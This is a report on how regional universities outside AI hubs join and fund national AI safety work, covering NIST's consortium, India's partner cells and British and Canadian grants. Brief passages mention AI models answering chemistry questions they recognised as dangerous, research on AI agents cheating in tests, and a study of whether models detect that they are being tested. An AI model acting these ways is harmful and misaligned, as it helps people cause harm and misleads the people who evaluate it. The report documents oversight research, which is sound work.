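# Regional universities in national AI safety work: capacity, funding and training outside the main AI hubs

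## National AI safety work and the universities outside its centres

National AI safety bodies are government institutes and programmes that study and test AI systems and help set standards for them. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Both are small compared with the companies whose products they test, and both seek help from companies, non-profit groups and universities.

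AI hubs are metropolitan areas, such as the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where leading AI companies, safety evaluators and top-ranked AI departments cluster. A regional university is one outside any hub. How much it can contribute to national AI safety work depends on what the national bodies need done and what the university can offer.

### What the national bodies do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan and finds that they share the same functions. They do mostly experimental research, work on standards (agreed requirements or methods for an industry), and broker cooperation between governments, companies and the public. Their work centres on evaluation, which means structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. None of the three institutes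 has regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but is unusual in also being a regulator.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, says the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute would look for abilities that help someone do harm, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and signs that a system might escape human control. CAISI's present duties focus much more on national security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (the centre's newest name), it leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, checks rival countries' systems for back doors, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

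DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models, shows what this work involves and who does it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI built the test with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. Experts chose 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, the most capable at the time. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. More worryingly, when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway.

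The government chose chemistry as the subject and knew the risks, and Scale had the staff and experience to build the test. They announced their partnership in February 2025 and published this first result in October 2026.

### Why they need help

The most obvious reason is limited funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ExecutiveGov counts seventeen assignments for the centre under the administration's AI Action Plan. Splitting the budget evenly among them would give each less than $600,000 a year and leave nothing for the centre's other work.

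The British institute has more money, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. But it too relied on outsiders from the start. According to an early account of its methods, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations.

Skills are the other reason, since few civil servants are chemists who can judge whether an answer would really help a poisoner. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on what an Indian institute might look like, reported the view that a national institute could supply testing skills "not necessarily available within the government". Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, went further and argued that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind the systems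 everywhere. Taylor's opinion is informed by setting up the US centre, but it may not be disinterested because Taylor now runs an AI company.

### From safety institutes to new names

Britain set up the first national AI safety institute. The government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced an institute of the same name that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had listed seven jurisdictions with something similar. One was Canada, which had set aside C$50 million but had published no news of progress. Singapore had turned an existing centre into its institute, and Chaudhuri describes that centre as located within a research university.

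The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, members committed to research "together with the scientific community" and to joint work on testing. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India, which has since created the IndiaAI Safety Institute, is not among them.

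Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American institute as CAISI. In December the international network became a network for "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By late October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name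 does not limit the centre to machines cleverer than people.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, argues that the British change of name also removed the concerns of civil society from the institute's scope. The examples in Kyle's letter fit that reading because they omit bias and effects on democracy, both prominent in the 2023 paper. The US evidence is more mixed. CAISI's own list of risks covers only security, but when NIST relaunched its consortium of outside organisations in May 2026, it planned six working groups, including one on bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. As a result of the shift, a university department strong in cybersecurity or toxicology now has an easier case to make to a national body than one that studies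 how AI affects welfare claimants.

The US centre has also been an unsteady partner. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt was partial or short, because NIST has since listed a new draft guide from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

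### Two kinds of regional university

"Regional university" can mean a large research university far from an AI hub. Americans in higher education tend to use the phrase for an institution that mainly teaches, usually undergraduates from the surrounding area. An official who promises to "involve regional universities" may mean either, and the two can offer very different things.

A project on snow shows the difference between a research university and a teaching college. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, is paying for a network to monitor snow across northern New England. NSF's announcement lists the University of Vermont as one of two main recipients and the University of Maine at Farmington as one of several subrecipients, which get their share through a main recipient. The University of Vermont, its state's research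 university, trains doctoral students and has professors whose jobs include research and administrators who know how to run a federal grant. Farmington is a small public college whose staff mostly teach undergraduates. It has no doctoral programmes, so it has no doctoral students to put on a long project.

If a national safety body wanted a test like DualChem, Vermont could plausibly assign a team to it for a year or two. At Farmington, one or two professors would probably have to do the work between classes, unless someone paid for their time. A more realistic role for Farmington would be to review questions or supply local knowledge for someone else's project.

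Being a subrecipient on a grant is not proof of low capacity, though. The University of Maine, a research university, is also a subrecipient in the snow project, and Louisiana State University is a main recipient in one award from the same round and a subrecipient in another. Capacity depends on whether an institution could lead if it had to. One programme in Title 42 of the U.S. Code is open only to institutions outside the top 100 in federal research spending, averaged over three years. Its money can be spent on research staff, student stipends, instruments and administrative support, which these institutions tend to lack. The threshold is only a rough guide to capacity, because many serious research universities also fall below it.

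### How concentrated AI work is

*Mapping the AI economy* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, is the most detailed recent map of American AI activity. It sorts 195 metropolitan areas into six groups using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption (how far local organisations use AI).

| Group | Metro areas | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Unmatched on talent, innovation and adoption |
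| Star Hubs | 28 | Uniformly strong on all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Top performance on two, the third developing |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three |
| Others | 43 | Behind on several |

The two Superstars are San Francisco and San Jose, and the Bay Area accounts for 13 percent of AI-related job postings. According to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*, Superstars and Star Hubs together have 67 percent, which leaves a third for everywhere else in the study.

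That is lopsided, but perhaps less so than people in the Bay Area assume, and Brookings finds that the recent boom is starting to spread AI activity to more places. Job postings are an imperfect guide to safety work, because most employers want people to build or install AI, not to test whether it would help someone commit a poisoning. Dallas-Fort Worth ranked 13th overall with 22,043 AI-related postings in 2024, and a city can have that many without anyone who evaluates frontier models. The study doesn't count safety researchers. If they are located near the leading AI companies, as one would expect, their work is more concentrated than these figures suggest.

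### How a state becomes an EPSCoR jurisdiction

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a long-standing program, unrelated to AI, called the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR). It gives grants to build up research in states and territories that have historically received a small share of federal research funds. These states and territories are called EPSCoR jurisdictions.

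A state or territory qualifies for NSF's EPSCoR program if its share of the agency's research funding, averaged over several years, is no more than a set threshold, usually 0.75 percent. In 2008, according to NSF's *Criteria for Eligibility*, the agency looked at the three preceding years. NSF's later *EPSCoR Factsheet* uses a five-year average and adds a buffer for places close to the threshold, so that a state does not lose its status after a good year or two.

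NSF is not currently applying the threshold, because the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 froze the list of eligible jurisdictions for five years. NSF's *EPSCoR Criteria for Eligibility* lists the same 28 jurisdictions through fiscal year 2027: 25 states, including Alabama, Kansas, Nevada and Vermont, plus Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. NSF must give Congress an assessment of the criteria by the end of December 2026 and a report on any new ones by the end of 2028. Under the act, NSF must aim to give institutions in these jurisdictions 17 percent of most of its research and education money in fiscal 2026, rising to 20 percent in 2029.

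EPSCoR status is a poor guide to distance from an AI hub because it applies to whole states and covers every science NSF funds. New York is not on the list, so Binghamton University, which has a state-funded centre for AI testing but is hours from New York City, does not qualify. Universities in Rhode Island qualify, although Boston is about an hour away. Congress seems to have noticed the problem, since the 2028 report must also consider poorly funded regions in states that border EPSCoR states.

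### The case for wider participation

People who want more universities involved in national AI safety work argue that it needs more people than the hubs can supply, that researchers elsewhere know industries and communities that those in the hubs do not, and that academics are independent of the AI companies. These arguments sound reasonable, but the announcement of a partnership doesn't show that any of them is true.

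On the supply of people, Congress wrote into the EPSCoR law that scientific leadership requires "the participation of talented individuals nationwide", and Brookings warns that talent goes to waste in lagging regions. Both are discussing science or AI in general, and neither has measured how many people outside the hubs could evaluate a frontier model or learn to do so. It is also unclear whether a shortage of people is holding the national bodies back, since CAISI has so little money to pay them. NIST's consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop could find no public record of its meetings or accomplishments. Good evidence for this claim would be people trained at a regional university who then carried out tests that would not otherwise have happened.

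A more specific argument for involving regional universities is their local knowledge. Chaudhuri imagined an Indian institute with laboratories for uses of AI in agriculture, water and health. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continental institute that would work with universities and civil society groups to identify risks, and set up local teams on problems such as misinformation. The British founding paper suggested a panel of "geographically diverse, multidisciplinary experts" for risk assessment and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Regional universities do have this kind of knowledge. The round of NSF awards that funds the snow network also funds universities in Idaho, South Carolina and Nebraska to use AI on the problem of crops falling over before harvest.

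A national body that concentrates on weapons and cyber-attacks may have little use for a regional university's expert on wheat, unless it decides that its work includes AI failures in farming. The need for sector knowledge does not always favour universities outside the main hubs, either. Chaudhuri suggested basing the Indian institute in "a top-tier technology university".

Independence is the hardest claim to judge. The British founding paper called for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", because the companies that made the strongest systems did most of the testing themselves and nobody outside could verify the results. But the paper gave that role to government. Araujo and colleagues report a worry that the institutes have grown too close to industry to be impartial, and CAISI now describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the US government. A university with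 no frontier model to sell avoids one obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs access to the models, and the companies decide who gets it. In May 2026, for example, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under agreements between those companies and the government.

Governments can apply pressure too. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that this could mute the centre's findings. A university under contract to the centre would face the same problem indirectly. Its independence would depend on the terms of the contract, specifically who pays, who supplies the model, and whether anyone can block publication of the results.

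## How universities join national safety bodies

An American university usually starts national AI safety work by joining the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026. Members join by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The consortium admits a wide range of organisations but does not pay them. In India, a university applies to set up a partner cell, a unit on its own premises that carries out work assigned by the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Indian partners take on more than consortium members do and may get a grant, but IndiaAI has published very little about the results of its call for partners.

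### Applying to the NIST consortium

NIST announced its AI safety consortium in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) and invited universities, companies and non-profit groups to help develop a "new measurement science" for AI, meaning agreed ways to find out how well AI systems work and how safe they are. It had received more than 600 letters of interest by the deadline of 15 January 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* gives the membership as more than 200 in early February 2024, and it later passed 280. Fewer than half of the applicants therefore seem to have become members. NIST has not said how many it turned down, and some may have lost interest or been unwilling to sign the contract.

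An organisation that missed the deadline had to wait until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the consortium and invited new members. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, organisations, including those abroad, can now apply at any time, and the agency reviews their letters in batches, probably twice a year. Only organisations are eligible, so a professor can't join as an individual.

NIST estimates that the web form for the letter of interest takes about five minutes to complete. The university describes the role it wants to play, the expertise it would bring, and any data, models or services it would use in the work. It also names a principal investigator, the researcher who would lead its part. If the university hasn't chosen the rest of its team, it can type "UNKNOWN".

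NIST then screens the applicant under internal procedures that it does not describe. It selects organisations with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so in theory a small college does not have to be stronger than MIT to get a place. NIST may still judge ability during screening, since it invited "technically capable organizations".

A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. The signatory must have the legal authority to bind the university, so it will often be an administrator rather than the professor who wanted to join. NIST may offer a different kind of agreement to organisations that can't legally enter into a CRADA, but it doesn't have to.

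The university must list in the CRADA everyone who takes part, including people who help informally or briefly and people who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. Adding someone requires an amendment, and that person can't start until NIST has returned the completed document. In July 2026, NIST was postponing these staffing changes until it finished updating members' contracts for the relaunch.

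This is a nuisance for a research university, where a professor might have the same two doctoral students on a project for years and only has to name them once. At a teaching college, the assistant is more likely to be an undergraduate who is free for one semester and could graduate before the paperwork comes back.

Membership also doesn't guarantee a part in the most sensitive work. If the consortium takes up research related to national security, NIST alone will decide who joins those groups and will impose extra security requirements on them, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. Because CAISI focuses on security, a university could be a member for years without working on the tests that matter most to the centre. CAISI has separate agreements for those tests with a few closer partners. NIST (2026) said in a March briefing that these included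 Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois.

### Whether membership pays

Universities receive no funding from NIST through membership in its AI consortium. The federal law that authorises cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research, but not funds to a partner outside the federal government. Under NIST's sample agreement for another consortium, *Food Nutrition and Safety (FNS) Measurements and Methods Consortium*, the agency "cannot contribute funds" to a collaborator. The AI consortium's agreement is made under the same law, so it almost certainly has an equivalent clause.

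Members may have to pay an annual fee, which VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported as $1,000 when the consortium launched. NIST does not mention a fee in its current FAQs or on the application form, so it may have dropped the fee or may disclose it only in the contract.

Even if the fee remains, $1,000 is a small sum for a university, and staff time is likely to cost far more. NIST expects members to supply technical expertise and also wants contributions such as models, data, infrastructure and meeting space. A research university can spare a few staff hours a week more easily than a college like Farmington can.

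### How the terms changed

NIST has also changed the expertise it wants from members. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST sent them an updated agreement in early March 2025. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reported that NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected and had told partner scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias." The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

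The cuts look larger when one compares the 17 areas of expertise in the 2023 notice with the 11 on today's application form. NIST dropped seven: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, the study of how people and AI work together, and socio-technical methods, which examine a system along with the people and institutions around it. It added one, security vulnerabilities. The loss of red teaming is odd, because CAISI still does it. In the March 2026 briefing, NIST described a system the centre built to search automatically for attacks that work against AI agents.

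A sociologist who studies how nurses respond to a hospital's AI system would now have to present that research as work on governance, testing or workforce skills.

The May 2026 relaunch went further in the same direction. NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply. According to the announcement, they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, though NIST (2026) said in the formal notice only that they "may be asked" to. By late July, the agency had sent a draft amendment to every original member whose agreement was still active.

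NIST planned to divide the work among six task groups:

- One will write "zero drafts", early texts that NIST hands to standards organisations, on how to check that an AI system meets its requirements.
- A second will develop tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme called ARIA.
- A third will look for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
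- A fourth, called BENGAL, will study bias and other weaknesses of generative AI, such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.
- A fifth will produce standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- The last, on chemical and biological security, is a group from the old consortium that NIST is restarting.

Much of this work is drafting, reviewing and discussion, which a university can do without powerful computers or access to unreleased models. For a regional university with one or two interested professors, joining a group like the one on documentation is probably more realistic than testing frontier models.

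The bias group also partly reflects the turn towards security. NIST will run it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and its stated goal is to let analysts use large language models with confidence in intelligence work. It might therefore have little work for researchers who study discrimination in hiring.

NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. It updated the member list and the application form in October, but neither contains any news of what the task groups have done.

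### What members may say in public

The amended CRADA limits members' statements about the consortium to a short approved text. In it, the member says that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or endorse any that members use. Members can also repost NIST's own announcements. To publish something like an opinion article, they must first send NIST the draft for clearance. NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against members whose statements go beyond the text.

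Universities said much more about their participation under the old agreement. The University of South Dakota, a public research university, was the only member of the Department of Commerce's AI safety consortium in its state. *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* named KC Santosh, who chairs the university's computer science department, as principal investigator and listed Santosh's topics as risk management, synthetic content, red teaming, and safety and security. Santosh said the university would contribute AI models, risk assessment tools and algorithms. In Atlanta, the AUC Data Science Initiative, which belongs to a consortium of historically Black colleges and universities, said it looked forward to engaging other such institutions in the work.

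These were only promises, but they were specific enough to check later. A university that joined today and published as much detail would go beyond the approved text. NIST's rule is understandable, since a company could easily use its membership to suggest that the government had approved its products. That risk is much smaller when a university tells the public what its staff have been doing.

It is also unclear how the limits affect research papers, because NIST's guidance covers social media and opinion articles but not academic publishing. A professor would want to settle that before signing, because universities hire and promote people for their papers.

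### Which universities are members

NIST's lists are the best evidence of who has joined. NIST published the first on 7 February 2024 and updated the current one on 20 October 2026. In the table below, each university, college or medical school counts once, even if NIST lists it under several names (the University at Albany is on the current list twice). A university's institutes and laboratories count as part of it, but hospitals and independent research organisations are excluded. Location means the main campus, so Cornell is in Ithaca despite its campus in New York City. The AI hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston, New York and London. "Mainly teaching" means an institution without a large research programme, like Farmington.

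| Academic members | 7 February 2024 | 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In an AI hub | 3 | 4 |
| Outside the hubs, research | 30 | 36 |
| Outside the hubs, mainly teaching | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 41 |

On both dates, about nine in ten academic members were outside the hubs, but that proportion depends heavily on which areas count as hubs. Washington, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh could also count, and Pittsburgh has Carnegie Mellon, whose AI department is one of the strongest in the world. With those three areas included as hubs, 23 of 36 members were outside the hubs in 2024 and 30 of 41 in 2026. That is still a majority in both years, so distance from Silicon Valley has not kept universities out of the consortium.

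But very few mainly teaching institutions have joined. The first list had three: Scripps College in California, the Atlanta University Center, whose members mostly teach undergraduates, and Capitol Technology University in Maryland. Only Capitol Technology is on the current list, and it is in the Washington suburbs, not far from NIST's headquarters. The consortium does involve regional research universities such as Oklahoma and Iowa State, but hardly any colleges like Farmington.

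Few of the 28 EPSCoR jurisdictions, which get little federal research money, have an academic member, but the number is growing. The four academic members from these jurisdictions in 2024 were Iowa State, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Wichita State. Mississippi and South Dakota had joined them by October 2026, leaving 22 jurisdictions with no academic member.

Twenty-eight institutions are on both lists. Wichita State is listed through its National Institute for Aviation Research, and South Carolina through its AI Institute. Wichita is a centre of aircraft manufacturing, so Wichita State's listing fits the argument that regional universities can offer knowledge of a local industry. Eight institutions are only on the first list, including Stanford, Princeton and the Atlanta University Center. Thirteen are only on the second, including South Dakota, Mississippi, the University of California,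 Berkeley, and two foreign universities, Genoa and Queen Mary University of London.

NIST gives no reasons for these changes, and a university missing from the current list hasn't necessarily withdrawn. The list has about 190 entries, although NIST said in March 2026 that more than 290 organisations had joined through the consortium agreement. NIST may now list only members that have signed the amendment, in which case some of the missing universities may just be taking longer to complete their legal review. Universities that are new to the list may not be new members either. South Dakota, for example, joined while the consortium still had its old name.

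The lists also don't show how much each member does, so a university that leads a task group would look the same as one whose professor has never attended a meeting.

### What the consortium has produced

NIST published the consortium's goals as nine areas of work, ranging from guidance on red teaming to tools for authenticating digital content. It also announced at least one meeting, in December 2024, when members gathered in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland, to review their work and plan more. FedScoop's complaint that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments is a little too strong, but neither the list of goals nor the announcement shows what the members achieved.

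NIST promised in the 2023 notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and later repeated the promise on the consortium's web page. The current application form has almost the same sentence without those words. NIST says in the form that it will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, but it does not offer the list to anyone else.

NIST as a whole has published a lot. Its March 2026 briefing listed draft guidelines for making automated evaluations valid and reproducible, a document on statistical models for evaluations, and another on monitoring AI systems after release. The agency had also released research on how AI agents cheat in tests, and outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing and one on documentation. Two of the new task groups cover the same subjects as those outlines, so they seem to continue work NIST had already begun.

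None of this shows what the consortium contributed. The briefing presents the evaluation guidelines as CAISI's work and the zero drafts as a NIST pilot project. It describes the consortium as a source of partners and as something that NIST planned to "re-envision". Member universities may well have commented on drafts or suggested test questions, but NIST has not published who did what. FedScoop's criticism therefore still applies to the consortium, though it would be unfair to NIST. A university that did useful work also has no public record of it to cite when it asks for funding, and the limits on public statements make such a record harder to create.

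### Partner cells in India

In 2024, India's government consulted people from industry, universities, civil society and international bodies on the design of its institute, according to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. It spread the work across several organisations rather than basing the institute in a single university, as Chaudhuri had suggested. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced an institute with a small centre and research institutions and companies around it in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The ministry said their research would use Indian datasets and take account of the country's languages and social conditions.

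The call for partners opened on 9 May 2025 with a one-month deadline, which IndiaAI, the government division that runs the national AI programme, later extended to 9 July. It was open to the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs, the country's most prestigious engineering schools), the National Institutes of Technology (NITs), central and state universities, and private colleges with AI programmes. Companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could also apply. All applicants had to show technical expertise in AI and have the necessary infrastructure, which would have ruled out many small colleges. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, but IndiaAI encouraged joint applications with a clear division of labour, so a small university could apply as the junior partner of a stronger one.

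Each chosen partner sets up its own cell, and the institute assigns the cell's work based on the partner's expertise and the areas it proposed in its application. The institute can change the assignment as needs change. This relationship is closer than membership of the NIST consortium, whose members offer expertise and take part in shared groups. An Indian cell is supposed to act as part of the national institute and carry out a technical job on its behalf. IndiaAI told applicants to follow the terms that govern its grants, so cells may also receive funding.

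A university gives up some freedom in return. If the institute wants a tool for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and the university's best people work on fairness in lending, the university may have to move staff or hire new ones. It also has to keep a unit running as assignments change. A large IIT could probably manage this more easily than a state university with only a few AI researchers.

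So far there is little evidence by which to judge the arrangement. IndiaAI's page for the call doesn't name any chosen partners or describe any work by a cell. The call shows how the network was meant to operate and that the government wanted it to reach well beyond Delhi and Bengaluru, but not that any regional university has done safety work through a cell.

### India's project calls

More is known about a separate Indian scheme, in which IndiaAI picks individual research projects on safe and trustworthy AI. It began before the institute existed. NDTV reported in October 2024 that IndiaAI had selected the first eight projects, and the ministry listed them when it announced the institute in January 2025.

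Institutions outside India's main AI hubs did well in that first round. If Delhi and Bengaluru count as the hubs, institutions elsewhere were the only academic applicants on five of the eight projects. IIT Jodhpur proposed ways to remove particular information from a trained model, and IIT Roorkee proposed synthetic data and other ways to reduce bias. A defence institute in Pune worked with a company on explainable AI for security in crowded places. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university headquartered near Coimbatore, worked with a government telecommunications centre to look for gaps in how people test large language models.

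The fifth was NIT Raipur, a public engineering institute in the central state of Chhattisgarh. Its project is to develop algorithms that reduce bias in medical AI, including in image analysis and diagnosis. It had no partner on the ministry's list, so a regional institution was chosen to run a national project alone. Its location might help, because a model trained on patients from a few big-city hospitals may work less well in places like Chhattisgarh. However, the ministry did not state in its short description whether the project will use local patients' data.

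IIT Dharwad, in the southern state of Karnataka, is working on a privacy project with IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi (a separate institute) and the telecommunications centre. The project aims to make federated learning, a method in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, more resistant to attacks. The ministry does not say which partner does what. Dharwad's involvement shows that a newer institute far from Delhi can join a national project, but not that it could lead one.

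The second round was far more competitive. IndiaAI opened it in December 2024, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Selects Five Nationwide Projects to Strengthen Safe and Trusted AI*, and a committee of experts reviewed the proposals. In October 2025 the government announced five winners from more than 400 entries, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*. The winning projects cover deepfake detection, forensic analysis, bias in AI models and security testing for generative AI. Tech Observer's list of winners includes a deepfake detection framework called Saakshya.

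The Indian applicants' odds were only a little better than one in a hundred. The NIST consortium seems to have accepted nearly half of its applicants, but it offered membership rather than project support. A regional university with limited time might reasonably prefer a five-minute form to a full proposal that will almost certainly fail. However, the successful Indian applicants received a defined project under their own name, which most members of the NIST consortium do not have. It is harder to tell what those applicants have achieved, because the government's announcements describe what the projects are meant to develop, not what they have finished.

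## Who pays for the work

Membership of the NIST consortium comes with no funding, so a university group that wants to test AI systems has to find money elsewhere. Britain and Canada offer grants specifically for AI safety, and regional universities have won a fair number of them, but most of the Canadian awards are too small to sustain a group. In the United States, regional universities can win much larger sums from general research programmes, but the latest awards don't pay for testing AI.

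### British safety grants

The UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme paid for research on "systemic" safety, meaning protection against the damage AI could do to hospitals, courts, telephone networks and the like. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 teams applied and 20 won up to £200,000 each, so the scheme cost at most £4 million. Outside reviewers drew up a shortlist of 82, an expert panel assessed it, and the institute made the final choice.

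Universities outside London, Oxford and Cambridge led nine of the 20 projects, counting each project by the first organisation on its entry. Universities in those three cities led eight. A company, a government workplace-safety laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute led one each. Two of the nine regional projects went to Edinburgh, which has one of Britain's oldest and strongest AI departments. If Edinburgh counts as a hub, the regional total falls to seven.

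Most of the seven are large research universities, such as Leeds, Glasgow and Southampton. Coventry, a former polytechnic with more of a teaching tradition, won an award to study the risks of using AI-generated data to develop self-driving vehicles. The city has a long history of making cars, so this may be a regional university getting money for something it knows unusually well.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, is much bigger. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 awards from more than 800 applications. With £27 million available, the average award is about £450,000. Applicants came from 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

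OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the money, about a fifth. This slightly weakens the argument that academics are useful because they are independent of AI companies, although its contribution goes into a common fund that a government institute runs.

The institute's announcement describes three of the winning projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, runs one, economists at Yale and MIT lead another, and the third is at Stanford. These recipients were already well known, but institutes tend to publicize their most famous winners, so the examples don't show where the other 57 awards went.

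At least one Alignment Project grant went to a smaller place, the German university town of Tübingen. The ELLIS Institute (2026) there announced that its grant would pay five researchers to work full time for two years on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, so if ELLIS received a single grant, it got at most £100,000 per researcher per year. That is enough for a proper research team, and winners can also get computing credits and advice from the AI Security Institute's staff.

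The UK AI Security Institute opened another scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put its total at £5 million. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants*.

Challenge Fund recipients are paid monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress, and the UK AI Security Institute set the same terms for the Alignment Project. A small college with little cash might have more trouble than a large university paying a researcher's wages while it waits, although the institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances.

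The bigger difficulty is that a university with staff on two-year contracts can't plan for what happens after the grant. In February 2026 the government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The institute has since closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

British universities can also apply for much smaller sums. The University of Warwick's *Supporting the UK's mission for advanced research in responsible AI* (2026) reports that the university was one of 11 institutions sharing £200,000 from another programme, Responsible AI UK. That averages about £18,000 each, which might pay for some workshops or a few months of a junior researcher's time.

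### Canadian safety grants

Canada's government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, to run a safety research programme for the Canadian institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the programme put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025. This is less than a tenth of the C$27 million. CIFAR didn't spend the whole C$2.4 million that year, because the figure matches the full value of the awards and two of them last for two years.

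CIFAR had announced 24 awards by the end of March 2026. The last column of the table shows how many had a first-named leader at a university outside Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, where Canada's three national AI institutes are based.

| Awards | Number | Size of each | Led from outside the three cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | 1 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | 0 |
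| Alignment Project awards, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year | 0 |
| Catalyst grants, March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | 4 |

That makes five of 24, and four of the five came in one round. The difference between the two Catalyst rounds probably has more to do with subject than with geography. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first round, in which nine of the ten leaders were Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. The government funds these researchers through its national AI strategy, and nearly all of them belong to one of the three institutes. Even the one leader from outside the three cities, Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia, was a member of Edmonton's institute.

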